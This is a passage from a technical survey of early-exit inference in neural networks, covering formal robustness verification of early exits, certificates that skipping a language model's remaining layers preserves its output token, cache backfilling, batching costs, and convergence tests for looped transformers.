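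The running example, with its constant set back to 2.4, shows both shortcuts. The exit's margin is 2.4 + 2·x2, so A's probability at the exit ranges from 59.9% to 98.8% over the square. With T = 0.55, every input exits early with answer A. The proof needs no relaxation because no ReLU comes before the exit. With T = 0.8, some inputs continue, but A's probability never drops below 0.2, so B cannot trigger the exit. The verifier must then bound the last layer, where α-CROWN's lower bound of 0.15 completes the proof.

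The work saved by the first shortcut depends on trace stability. An input's trace is the set of layers it runs through, and it is stable if every input in the ball has the same trace. When the trace is stable, the exponential part of the worst-case running time depends only on the neurons up to the exit. In a network with six layers of ten ReLU units, a stable exit after the second layer lowers the upper bound on the number of activation patterns from 2^60 to 2^20, or about a million.

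In the experiments, the trace often appeared to be stable. Among the verified ResNet-18 cases, 39 inputs took the first exit in normal use, and the proof also finished at that exit for 37 of them.

Elboher and colleagues added exits to trained image classifiers, trained the exits with the classifiers' weights frozen, and used α,β-CROWN as the verifier. The table gives the mean time for cases proved robust, with a limit of 30 minutes per case. Both columns are for networks with exits.

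| Network | Basic algorithm | With both shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, six fully connected layers | 13 s | 1.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 57 s | 7.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 409 s | 43 s |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | no proofs | 1,532 s |

In a separate comparison on ResNet-18, the total time spent on successful proofs fell from 1.55 hours without exits to 0.37 hours with them. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 14 of 25 cases at ε = 0.001 with exits and none without them, even with a two-hour limit. At ε = 0.01, it proved none either way.

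The speedup over networks without exits may be somewhat overstated. α,β-CROWN could not express the new property directly, so Elboher and colleagues split it into smaller queries. To keep the comparison fair, they did the same for the ordinary networks, but this may not be the fastest way to verify them.

The exit's position also affects the network's accuracy and how many cases the verifier can prove. With a single exit after ResNet-18's first block, the network was 87.6% accurate, and the verifier proved 121 cases and left 190 undecided. With the exit after the second block, accuracy was 89.2%, but the verifier proved 85 cases and left 227 undecided.

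None of these proofs establishes agreement, because the property never compares an exit's answer with the last layer's answer to the same input. The invented exit that always outputs B would pass, although it disagrees with the full-depth network at every point. The first shortcut even ends the proof without examining the later layers, which could change the answer. For the same reason, the 14 CIFAR-100 proofs don't show whether the original network is robust. They apply to a different classifier, which has the same weights but sometimes exits early.

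### How many layers there are to skip

Researchers estimate the possible savings with an oracle, a test that uses the last layer's output to pick the earliest layer that would have done as well. An oracle saves no time itself because it has to run the whole model first, but it shows roughly how much time a perfect exit rule could save.

For CALM's eight-layer T5 decoder, the oracle used on average 1.53 layers per token for summaries, 1.3 for translation and 1.2 for answering questions. Summary quality barely changed. However, the model was small, and every layer had been trained to predict tokens.

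In *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models*, Shan, Meng and colleagues (2024) applied the same test to Llama 2 chat models without such training. The first layer with the right top token was on average 20.7 to 23.5 of 32 in the 7B model and 23.5 to 25.5 of 40 in the 13B model, depending on the task. A perfect exit rule would therefore skip an average of 27% to 41% of the layers. Ordinary confidence rules did not find these layers reliably unless the model had been trained for early exit.

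Newer models seem to offer less room for early exit. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) used an oracle that exits once a layer's logits are similar enough to the final ones. They set the similarity threshold to skip as many layers as possible while losing at most five percentage points of accuracy. The table shows the share of layers skipped on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

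| Model | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to better training, which leaves fewer redundant layers. In Pythia-12B, the middle layers became less like the last one over successive training checkpoints. Instruction tuning had a similar effect on Qwen3 4B. However, larger models generally scored higher on the paper's measure of suitability for early exit, and GPT-OSS-20B is a clear exception to the decline.

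These percentages probably understate how often the choice of token is already settled. Requiring similar logits across the whole vocabulary is much stricter than requiring the same argmax, which is all that agreement needs. This may explain most of the difference between the 2% to 5% for Llama 2 7B in the table and the 27% to 35% that Shan and colleagues found for its chat version. Wei and colleagues also used no trained exits. A version of Llama 3 8B trained for early exit scored 0.54 on their suitability measure, compared with 0.46 for the original.

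*River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) found more potential for early exit in the small Llama 3.2 1B with trained exit layers. If exit decisions and the repair of missing cache entries took no time, choosing the earliest matching layer for each token would make the model 3.3 times as fast on GSM8K, with a 6% drop in accuracy. The working system achieved speedups of 1.53 to 2.16 times in tests. It replaces the remaining layers with faster 4-bit copies rather than skipping them entirely.

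A high exit rate does not guarantee a large speedup. *TIDE* (2026) reports that 99% of generated tokens exited early in tests on two 8B reasoning models, but throughput rose by at most 8.1%.

The savings also depend on the kind of text. Kaplan put a readout at layer 14 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5 1.5B and set a separate threshold for each kind of text so that 90% of early tokens were acceptable. The model could then emit 96% of tokens early in arithmetic word problems but only 8% in explanations written in Chinese. On the 7B model, with a threshold of 0.85 for every kind of text, the estimated speedups ranged from 1.13 to 1.38. Timings on a laptop were within about 2% of the estimates.

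Arithmetic had the largest speedup on the 7B model, but many answers were wrong. The next table shows how many of 60 new problems each model solved when it could exit at half depth.

| Model | Full depth | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60 | 11 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60 | 34 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | 40 | 28 |

At the 0.7 threshold, 87.4% of the 7B model's tokens on arithmetic were acceptable, the highest rate for any kind of text. This rate can be high even when the answers are wrong, because only about five of the roughly 200 tokens in a response give the answer. When asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, the model with early exits began with a plausible explanation and then wrote that the distance was 1,000 miles.

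## What a certificate for skipping the remaining layers would need

When a language model finishes layer i, the newest token has one known residual-stream vector. If the model also has the cached vectors that the deeper layers use, those layers can produce only one result, so the perturbation set is a single point. Certifying the output for a single point saves no computation. IBP on a box of radius zero multiplies the centre by every weight matrix, which amounts to running the layers. A wider box needs a second multiplication for the radii, and CROWN and zonotopes take even longer.

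Most of the computation for a useful certificate must therefore happen before the token arrives. The certificate can use bounds computed once from the weights, or one proof that covers a whole region of states and so applies to many tokens.

*LAWS* (Magarshak, 2026) proposes a system that uses both ideas. It keeps a library of functions that take little compute, each of which replaces the model for queries close enough to an earlier query. The allowed distance comes from a Lipschitz constant for the whole model, which Magarshak derives from the weights. The paper contains theorems but no experiments. Its definition of distance is also doubtful, because the distance between two queries grows with the amount of text they share, when it should shrink.

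Xie and Alanwar proved a limit on how much one shared proof can cover. For recurrent models whose memory fades, no single certificate can show that the model still acts on an earlier piece of information however much text follows. Once enough text has followed, two inputs that differ only in that information have nearly the same logits, so they cannot both keep a clear margin for different answers. The result holds for boxes, zonotopes and linear bounds. It does not carry over directly to transformers, which can attend to a distant token as strongly as to a near one.

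### A certificate from the size of the remaining updates

The simplest precomputed certificate bounds how far the remaining layers can move the residual stream. The version below is an illustration, not a published system.

Let r be the newest token's residual vector after layer i, and let u_k be the update that layer k adds to it. After the final layer, the vector is r + Σu_k, summed over the remaining layers. Suppose that for each of these layers we have an upper bound B_k on the length of u_k that holds for any text.

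The model then applies a final RMS normalization with gain Γ (a diagonal matrix of learned scales) and no bias, and multiplies the result by the output matrix. Let w_b be the row of this matrix that belongs to token b. Normalization divides the whole vector by one positive number, which rescales all the logits equally and leaves the argmax unchanged. We can therefore ignore the division, and the full-depth model prefers token a to token b exactly when

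(w_a − w_b)·Γ(r + Σu_k) > 0.

The part that contains r is known. The updates can lower the left side by at most the length of Γ(w_a − w_b) times their own total length. Token a is therefore safe if, for every other token b,

(w_a − w_b)·Γr > ‖Γ(w_a − w_b)‖ · ΣB_k.

The gap is the left side of the inequality, and the norm is the factor ‖Γ(w_a − w_b)‖. In a hypothetical example, the runner-up has a gap of 6 and a norm of 0.8, another token has a gap of 7 and a norm of 1.5, and B_k is 3 for every layer. The table shows the right side.

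| Rival | Gap | Norm | Four layers left | Two layers left | One layer left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 6 | 0.8 | 9.6 (fails) | 4.8 (passes) | 2.4 (passes) |
| Another token | 7 | 1.5 | 18 (fails) | 9 (fails) | 4.5 (passes) |

With two layers left, a test that checked only the runner-up would pass, although the other token could still win. The gap divided by the norm is the distance from r to the nearest vector at which a and b tie. This distance is 7.5 for the runner-up but only 4.7 for the other token, so the token with the second-highest logit is not always the one that needs the smallest change in r to tie with the top token.

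The inequality also means that the test can pass only if the remaining bounds B_k add up to less than the length of r. This is because the gap equals the length of r times the norm of Γ(w_a − w_b) times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and a cosine never exceeds 1.

If the final normalization or the output layer had a bias, the test could not ignore the division, because the division does not rescale a bias. The test would also need bounds on the divisor.

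### Checking every rival in the vocabulary

One multiplication by the output matrix gives the gaps for all rivals at once. The norms are harder to obtain because there is one for every pair of tokens, and GPT-2's vocabulary has about 1.26 billion pairs. Storing the norms at two bytes each would take 2.5 gigabytes, about ten times as much as the weights of the smallest GPT-2.

The system can avoid the table in two ways. It can wait until it knows a and compute the norms for that token, which takes a second multiplication of the same size. Or it can store one number per token and replace the norm with the upper bound ‖Γw_a‖ + ‖Γw_b‖. This bound is far too large for two tokens with nearly equal output vectors, and such tokens often have similar scores. Bounds that rule out whole groups of tokens could reduce the work further.

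### Where the bounds B_k come from

Most current language models normalize the input of each attention and feed-forward sublayer. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, proves two facts that make a bound possible:

- Normalization caps the size of each sublayer's input, however large the residual stream has grown.
- Attention returns a weighted average of value vectors, so its result is never longer than the longest of them.

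For a model of width n, RMS normalization with a largest gain of g returns a vector of length at most g√n. Multiplying by the value matrix W_V lengthens it by at most the spectral norm ‖W_V‖, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. *When to Stop Reusing* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, derives this limit on value vectors to study training. The head's output matrix W_O then stretches the average in the same way, so one attention head adds a vector of length at most

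‖W_O‖ · ‖W_V‖ · g√n.

This holds for every context length and attention pattern, so the certificate needs no relaxation of softmax or the query–key products. The limit on the whole attention sublayer is the sum of the limits on its heads.

Feed-forward networks in Llama-style models multiply two functions of the same input, so the limit grows with the square of the input length. If every gain, matrix norm and row length were 1, a model of width 4,096 would have a limit of 64 for each attention head and 4,096 for the feed-forward network. The worked example assumed a limit of 3 for a whole layer.

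### How large the updates are in real models

The problem is partly that these limits are loose and partly that some real updates are very large. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found at most four extreme values among about 40,000 in each hidden state examined in Llama 2 7B. They were often several orders of magnitude above the median. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such values first appear in one layer, where the normalization and the feed-forward weights jointly produce them. The residual stream then carries them to deeper layers.

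An exit after that layer could leave its large update out of the sum. However, *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the last layers, such as layers 39 and 40 of a Llama model, also produce massive values. A late exit would skip these layers, so their B_k must be large enough to cover those values.

Average updates show a similar pattern. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the length of each layer's update relative to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems. The ratio dropped sharply near the middle of the model but rose again in the last few layers. An average cannot serve as B_k, since some text may produce a larger update. Still, the rise at the end is bad for this certificate, because the sum includes the last layers wherever decoding exits early.

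No published work appears to have measured B_k for a trained language model, or to have certified that a model could skip its remaining layers. The nearest measurements are Lipschitz constants. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) used the auto_LiRPA library to certify that, within a ball of radius 1, five feed-forward networks of TinyLlama (22 layers, 1.1 billion parameters) multiply a change in their input by at most about 1,100 to 1,900. Combining these figures with bounds on attention gave limits of about 160,000 to 600,000 for whole layers. These limits guarantee only that a change of length 0.01 in a layer's input alters its output by at most about 1,600 for the layer with the lowest limit and 6,000 for the one with the highest.

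Training can lower a model's Lipschitz bound, but it makes the model less accurate. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) restricted the weights of language models with 145 million parameters. A model with a Lipschitz constant below 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy raised the proven bound to 10^264. That model's largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, so the bound is a poor guide to its usual behavior.

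The closest guarantee for early exit is for image classifiers. In *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied residual networks trained together with their exits. Under assumptions about how well training succeeds, they proved that there is a confidence threshold at which every training image that exits early gets its correct label. The theorem does not cover new images, and it is about whether the label is correct rather than whether it matches the last layer's. On test images, the networks became more confident in their wrong answers at deeper layers.

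### Bounding updates by direction

An update matters only if it moves the state towards a rival, so a certificate can bound how far u_k lowers the margin of a over b instead of bounding the length of u_k. This reduction in the margin depends on the direction of u_k.

This is easy in models that normalize the output of each sublayer as well as its input, a design that *Peri-LN* (2025) describes. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, name OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 as examples. They point out that a normalized output always lies on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the learned scales. If γ is the vector of these scales and there is no bias, every update is γ multiplied, coordinate by coordinate, by a vector of length √n. It follows that

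- the update's length is at most √n times the largest entry of γ,
- the update lowers c·r by at most √n · ‖γ⊙c‖ for any direction c, where ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates.

Setting c to Γ(w_a − w_b) gives the bound the certificate needs. For a model of width 2 with γ = (3, 0.5) and c = (0.2, 1), the length bound allows the margin to fall by 4.3, but the directional bound allows only 1.1. The state can move far along the first coordinate, which hardly affects the margin between these two tokens.

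Even these bounds may be too large. Suppose all entries of γ are equal, with the same value in every sublayer, and all updates so far were at right angles to one another. After 30 of 32 layers, ignoring the initial embedding, r is √60 (about 7.7) times as long as one update. The last two layers add four more updates, so passing the test would require the cosine between r and Γ(w_a − w_b) to exceed 4/7.7, or 0.52, for every rival b. Such close alignment with thousands of different directions seems unlikely.

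In models without output normalization, a verifier could compute directional bounds in advance with IBP, CROWN or zonotopes. Input normalization already confines the sublayer's input to a known ball or ellipsoid, which would be the perturbation set. To avoid a separate calculation for every pair of tokens, the verifier could bound the sublayer's effect along each token's row of the output matrix, then add the bounds for a and b. Adding them loses any cancellation between the two rows. GPT-2's smallest version would need about 600,000 of these per-row bounds, one for each token in each layer.

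### Bounding updates by region

A ball that contains every possible input also contains many points that never occur as inputs. A verifier could instead divide the states that follow layer i into regions and compute a tighter B_k for each. At run time, the system would check which region contains r and look up its bounds. The proof must also cover everything the deeper layers could read from earlier tokens, and it must follow the region through each layer in turn. Ladner and Althoff's block-by-block scheme ran into this difficulty when one block's outputs fell outside the next block's box.

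The cache can tighten the attention bounds. If it has complete entries for earlier tokens, the system can record the length of the longest value vector stored for each head and use that instead of the worst-case limit for every token but the newest. This takes one number per head in each layer, which the system can update as each token arrives.

### Bounding the error of a cheap substitute

The updates may be large but predictable. Let T(r) be a quick estimate of everything the remaining layers would add, and let δ be a proven limit on the length of its error. The test becomes

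(w_a − w_b)·Γ(r + T(r)) > ‖Γ(w_a − w_b)‖ · δ.

Early exits need a substitute T in any case. In Kaplan's half-depth test, applying the output matrix directly gave an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time. The full-depth choice always counts as acceptable, so a sound test that can certify only the token chosen this way could pass for at most 1.4% of those tokens. A fitted readout matrix did far better. T could be such a matrix or a 4-bit copy of the skipped layers, like those in River-LLM.

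What remains is to prove δ. Andric proved a theorem for replacing layers one at a time and checked the proof in Lean. If the substitute for layer i has an error of at most ε_i, and layer j multiplies differences by at most L_j, the final error is at most

Σ_i ε_i · Π_{j>i} L_j.

Multiplying the constants that Andric measured gives a bound that is far too large. In one experiment, scaling down the feed-forward update in layer 15 of TinyLlama changed that layer's output by up to 4.26 and the final state by up to 42.2, a tenfold increase. Even if each of the six remaining layers had the smallest measured constant, the theorem would allow the change to grow by a factor of about 10^31.

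Andric's certificates also do not supply the ε_i that the theorem requires, because they record only the largest error on a fixed set of prompts, and the error on another prompt could be larger. The substitutes were exact copies of the original layers, so the experiments tested the software more than the approximation.

A certificate could treat the skipped layers as one block and track the difference between that block and its substitute, as differential zonotopes do. The parts they share would then cancel before the errors multiply. The closest published certificate is Ladner and Althoff's for transcoders, which covers one feed-forward network at a time.

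### Cache entries for the skipped layers

A token that exits after layer i has no keys or values in the deeper layers, but later tokens that pass through those layers need them for attention. Schuster and colleagues copied the exit state into every skipped layer and computed keys and values from it, accepting some error.

In *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models*, Bae, Ko and colleagues (2023) measured how much summary quality drops when an oracle chooses where each token exits. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure overlap with a reference summary. Its last column gives the similarity between the exit state and the final state, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

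| Summaries of | Model | Full depth | Oracle exits, copied states | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats (SAMSum) | T5-small | 44.84 | 44.17 | 0.913 |
| Chats (SAMSum) | T5-large | 48.82 | 47.58 | 0.809 |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | T5-small | 37.82 | 37.60 | 0.902 |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | T5-large | 41.15 | 40.15 | 0.792 |
| Several articles (Multi-News) | LongT5-base | 37.62 | 29.63 | 0.724 |
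| Patents (BIGPATENT) | LongT5-base | 49.68 | 44.99 | 0.686 |

Every token emitted early matched the last layer's prediction, but the summaries still got worse, especially long ones. The last layer's predictions were computed from copied states, so they were no longer those of the unmodified model. A certificate for each token is therefore not enough unless it refers to the unmodified model's computation.

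Exact backfilling solves this problem. Bae and colleagues let consecutive tokens that exit early wait until a token needs the deep layers, then run all of them through those layers in parallel. If exits happen only after layer i, the residual-update certificate combined with backfilling reproduces the full-depth text. The proof is by induction over tokens, with the hypothesis that the text so far matches the full-depth model's, all cache entries up to layer i are exact, and every deeper entry is either exact or marked as missing.

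1. The newest token runs through the first i layers. They read only exact entries, so r is exact.
2. If the test passes, the full-depth model would make the same choice. The missing entries do not matter here, because B_k limits the update whatever those entries contain. The system marks this token's deeper entries as missing.
3. If the test fails, the system fills in all missing entries, runs the remaining layers and takes the argmax, exactly as the full-depth model would.

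In both cases, the assumptions hold again for the next token. Testing at several depths requires more bookkeeping. If a token exits after layer 10, it leaves a gap at layer 11 that the model must fill when it processes the next token, even if that token exits after layer 20.

Backfilling undoes most of the saving in arithmetic. To fill the last layer's keys and values for a token, the model has to run every layer before it, so it skips only the rest of the last layer and the output matrix. It avoids this work for a token only if no later token in the text fails the test. Backfilling can still save time, because the model reads the deep layers' weights from memory once for all the waiting tokens. With a little more work, the same pass gives the full-depth prediction for each of them. Bae and colleagues use these predictions to adjust their confidence threshold, but the predictions could also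 reveal a wrong early token without any certificate.

The alternative is to keep copied states and treat their error as a perturbation. Suppose that copying changes each attention score by at most η and each value vector by at most ν. Emadi's analysis of softmax implies that the attention weights then change by at most η in total, so a head's output moves by at most

ν + η · (length of the longest value vector).

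For η = 0.1, ν = 0.2 and a longest value vector of 5, that is 0.7. The next layer receives the disturbed state as well as its own copied entries, so the errors build up. *Stopping Computation for Converged Tokens in Masked Diffusion-LM Decoding* (2026) derives a limit of this kind for models that repeatedly refine all tokens of a text. In its formula, each layer multiplies a difference by at most one plus the product of the Lipschitz constants of the layer's parts. If that product were only 1 in every layer, 32 layers could multiply a difference by up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

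Actual errors may be much smaller. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B for earlier tokens, it hardly changed the computation for later ones, apart from some layers at the very top. But that result doesn't bound the error. With copied states, running every layer is also no longer a safe fallback, because once the cache contains errors, the resulting token may still differ from the full-depth model's choice. Tokens that run every layer therefore need a certificate too.

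### Rounding, batches and sampling

The inequality assumes exact arithmetic, but the deployed model rounds each time it adds an update to the residual stream. In bfloat16, adding to a vector of length 100 can introduce an error of length 0.4. Two additions per layer would raise B_k from 3 to 3.8 in the worked example, before counting errors inside the sublayers. The number of requests a server processes together can also change the order of additions, so even the full-depth model may choose different tokens in different batches. The certificate has to allow for this variation unless the operator fixes the order of additions.

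Batches raise another problem when some tokens pass the test and others fail. Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, tested a majority rule on a version of Llama 2 13B trained for early exit. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the rule forced 28.4% of tokens to exit even though they had failed the confidence test. Accuracy fell to 13.2%, compared with 43.0% when each request ran alone. A certified system cannot use such a rule, because every token that exits needs its own proof.

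Sampling a token can also be written as an argmax. The system divides each logit by a temperature τ, adds a random number ξ_b drawn separately for each token b from the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the largest result. A certificate could require that skipping the remaining layers give the same token as the full-depth model when both use the same random numbers. Liu and colleagues use this standard to compare batched with unbatched decoding.

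The final normalization no longer drops out, because it rescales the logits but not the random numbers. If s is its divisor at full depth, and the gain is applied separately as before, token a wins over b when

(w_a − w_b)·Γ(r + Σu_k) > s · τ · (ξ_b − ξ_a).

The divisor lies between (‖r‖ − ΣB_k)/√n and (‖r‖ + ΣB_k)/√n, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The test uses the upper limit for rivals whose random number is larger than a's, and the lower limit for the rest, or zero if the lower limit is negative. Among GPT-2's 50,256 rivals, the largest random number averages about 11.4, so a token with a low logit can still compete with a. Sampling methods that first discard improbable tokens would also need a proof that skipping the layers doesn't change which tokens are kept.

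### When the test saves time

If the test fails, the model simply runs the remaining layers, so the answer stays correct but the work spent on the test is lost. Measure all costs in layers. Let m be the number of layers skipped, h the cost of multiplying by the output matrix, t any further cost of the test, f the average cost of backfilling a token that passed, and p the share of tokens that pass. A passing token needs only one multiplication by the output matrix, while a failing one needs two. Testing therefore saves computation when

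t + (1 − p)·h < p·(m − f).

The table uses Kaplan's values of h, which are 5.0 layers for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger. It lists the pass rates that would be needed if backfilling required no computation. The last column is for a test that computes its norms with a second multiplication by the output matrix.

| Parameters | Layers skipped | Pass rate needed, stored norms | Pass rate needed, computed norms |
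|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2 | 71% | impossible |
| 1.5 billion | 14 | 26% | 53% |
| 7 billion | 2 | 55% | impossible |
| 7 billion | 14 | 15% | 29% |

In the worked example, the test passed with only one layer left to skip, which saves the least computation. Testing after every layer could find an earlier safe exit, but each failed test adds computation. Bae and colleagues found that ordinary early exit often lengthened total decoding time, partly because the system computed a confidence score at every layer.

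On a busy server, decoding time depends less on arithmetic than on how often the hardware reads the weights. Liu and colleagues report that Llama 2 70B took 25.4 milliseconds per step for 16 requests and 28.1 for 47. Backfilling several tokens in one pass therefore adds little time, but skipping the deep layers for a few tokens also saves little. If 90% of tokens can skip those layers, all 64 requests in a batch can skip them together only about once in 850 steps, so almost every step still reads the deep weights. Bae (2025) also warns in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* that savings per token can reduce the total output of a batched system.

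Liu and colleagues' DREX system delays tokens that fail the exit test and runs the deep layers for all of them every few steps. In their performance model, the delay helps only if the pass rate exceeds the share of layers before the exit. For a certificate that works two layers from the end of a 28-layer model, the pass rate would have to exceed 93%. Even if every token passed and the test took no time, decoding would be only 1.08 times as fast.

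## Other ways to guarantee or control an early stop

The residual-update certificate needs a separate bound for every skipped layer because each layer has its own weights. A looped model instead applies one block of layers repeatedly, and each pass is called a loop. Its full-depth answer is the one it gives after the maximum number of loops. Since the same function produces every later update, one property of that function can bound all of those updates.

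### A margin test for looped models

For a fixed input, let F be the function that one loop applies to the state, so that z_(t+1) = F(z_t). F contracts by a factor q on a region if

‖F(u) − F(v)‖ ≤ q‖u − v‖

for any two states u and v in the region, with q below 1. Let d be the length of the last step, from z_(t−1) to z_t. If both states lie in the region and no later state leaves it, the next step is at most qd long, the one after that at most q²d, and so on. The remaining movement is therefore at most

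qd + q²d + q³d + … = d · q/(1 − q).

The bound covers any number of further loops, because a finite part of the sum is smaller than the whole.

If the logits are linear in the state, with row w_b for token b, the full-depth model chooses token a whenever

(w_a − w_b)·z_t > ‖w_a − w_b‖ · d · q/(1 − q)

for every other token b.

Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, give a network small enough to test by hand. For the input (0.2, 0.5), it updates two numbers by

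- new s1 = ReLU(0.5·s1 − 0.1·s2 + 0.07),
- new s2 = ReLU(0.1·s1 + 0.5·s2 + 0.03),

and it chooses class 1 if s1 exceeds s2. The linear part rotates every difference between two states and multiplies its length by √0.26, or 0.51. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so q = 0.51 everywhere. The margin is s1 − s2, which changes by at most √2 times the movement of the state.

| Loop | State | Margin | Last step | Largest possible fall in margin | Test |
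|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.070, 0.030) | 0.040 | 0.076 | 0.112 | fails |
| 2 | (0.102, 0.052) | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.057 | fails |
| 3 | (0.116, 0.066) | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.029 | passes |

After three loops, the margin can never fall below about 0.02. It actually settles at 0.0385.

The test takes little computation, but it depends heavily on q. The factor q/(1 − q) is 1 for q = 0.5, 9 for q = 0.9 and 99 for q = 0.99. Too low a value of q makes the test unsound.

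Some language models have further layers between the loop and the output matrix, so the proof must also bound how much a change in the state can change those layers' output. The loop may also read different cache entries for earlier tokens on each pass, which changes F from pass to pass. If these changes can move the state by at most e in total over the remaining passes, the bound becomes (qd + e)/(1 − q).

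### Why a small step does not prove contraction

Looped models often stop when their state has almost stopped changing. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, use this rule in FPRM, a looped transformer for puzzles. They prove that the loop contracts if the weight it gives to its previous state, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the layers in the block, is below 1. Training does not enforce this condition, and they observed that the state sometimes oscillates without settling.

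Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning on the Simplex*, checked the states at which the public FPRM Sudoku model stops. The model solved 89% of 1,000 puzzles, but another loop would have changed the state by more than 0.1% of its size in every case, and by a median of 3.1%. After 8,000 steps, the loop still enlarged small differences in at least one direction on 75% of 128 puzzles. The contraction bound does not apply in those cases, even though most of the answers are correct.

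Steps can also shrink forever without the state settling. If step t has length 1/t, the hundredth step is 0.01 long, but the next hundred steps can move the state by 0.69 in total, and the total movement has no upper limit. The ratio of each step's length to the previous one's approaches 1, so no q below 1 bounds every ratio. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that the steps of Ouro, a looped language model, keep shrinking to a low level although the model never reaches a fixed point, meaning a state that another loop would leave unchanged.

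A single small step is even weaker evidence that the state has settled. Daulbaev and colleagues also trained a 201-million-parameter looped language model. After it commits to a token, its first few steps are small even when the state is far from settled. They therefore require a minimum number of steps before the model can commit again. In *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), one numerical solver stopped about as early as the others on maze puzzles but diverged if it kept running.

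*Solve the Loop* (2026) proves that the distance to the fixed point falls at least as fast as a power of the contraction factor. The proof assumes that the loop contracts near the fixed point and that the starting state is close enough, but the paper notes that an arbitrary trained block may not satisfy this. A designer can force contraction, but the model may then give worse answers. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* tested this by varying how strongly each loop mixes in the original puzzle. At the trained strength of 0.47, plain repetition reached a stable fixed point on 91% of Sudoku puzzles. Above 0.7, it settled within a few steps, but on a state that no longer solved the puzzle.

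### What measured convergence can save

In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) measured how quickly a looped language model's predictions settle. The model has 57 million parameters but uses about as much computation per token as an ordinary one with 135 million. Logan compared the output probabilities after successive loops using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average divergence fell from 0.39 at loop 2 to 0.00054 at loop 8 and 0.0000085 at loop 16. Half the tokens had settled by about loop 6, while 10% were still changing at loop 8. Whitespace settled earliest and content words latest.

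These figures give a rough estimate of q. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its 64-fold drop between loops 8 and 16 means that the changes shrink by about 23% per loop, or q ≈ 0.77. The remaining movement would then be about 3.4 times the last step. This estimate of q is an average over tokens, so it does not bound the slowest token, and it describes only the states that the model visited.

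Logan's exit rule stops a token once its KL divergence falls below a threshold. With an average of 4.94 loops, it matched the prediction loss of running eight loops for every token. A small classifier trained to predict when a token had settled needed 7.99 loops for the same loss. Because the loss is an average, individual tokens may differ from the full-depth choice. The rule saved no time in the experiment because the program ran every loop and discarded the unneeded results. Perfect batching could have made it about 1.5 times as fast. The results come from a single training run.

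*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that later tokens in Huginn, a looped language model, can settle before earlier ones, and that a token's position is a poor predictor of when it settles. A token that appears settled may therefore still depend on tokens that are changing. The contraction test must either track the whole text as one state or include the term e to account for these changes.

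### Learned halting heads

Some looped models have a halting head, a small layer that gives the probability of stopping after each loop. The model stops looping on a token once these probabilities add up to a threshold. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) trains such heads in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and a maximum of eight loops. It compares the average number of loops that the head predicts, the number that tokens actually run, and the number that a batch of 32 texts must run before its slowest token stops.

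| Parameters | Training of the head | Predicted | Run per token | Run per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 million | on a weighted mixture of all loops | 3.74 | 7.76 | 8.0 |
| 1.3 billion | on a weighted mixture of all loops | 3.61 | 7.61 | not measured |
| 140 million | on each loop separately | 4.33 | 3.11 | 4.71 |
| 370 million | on each loop separately | 4.07 | 2.83 | 4.40 |
| 770 million | on each loop separately | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4.37 |

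The heads trained on a mixture predicted an average of fewer than four loops, but their tokens ran for nearly all eight. The model stops a token when its cumulative stopping probability reaches 90%. If the last loop holds 18% of the probability, only 82% has accumulated before it, so the token runs all eight loops however low the average is. Training on each loop separately fixed this, but only with a strong penalty for stopping late, and these models used a stopping threshold of 30% instead of 90%.

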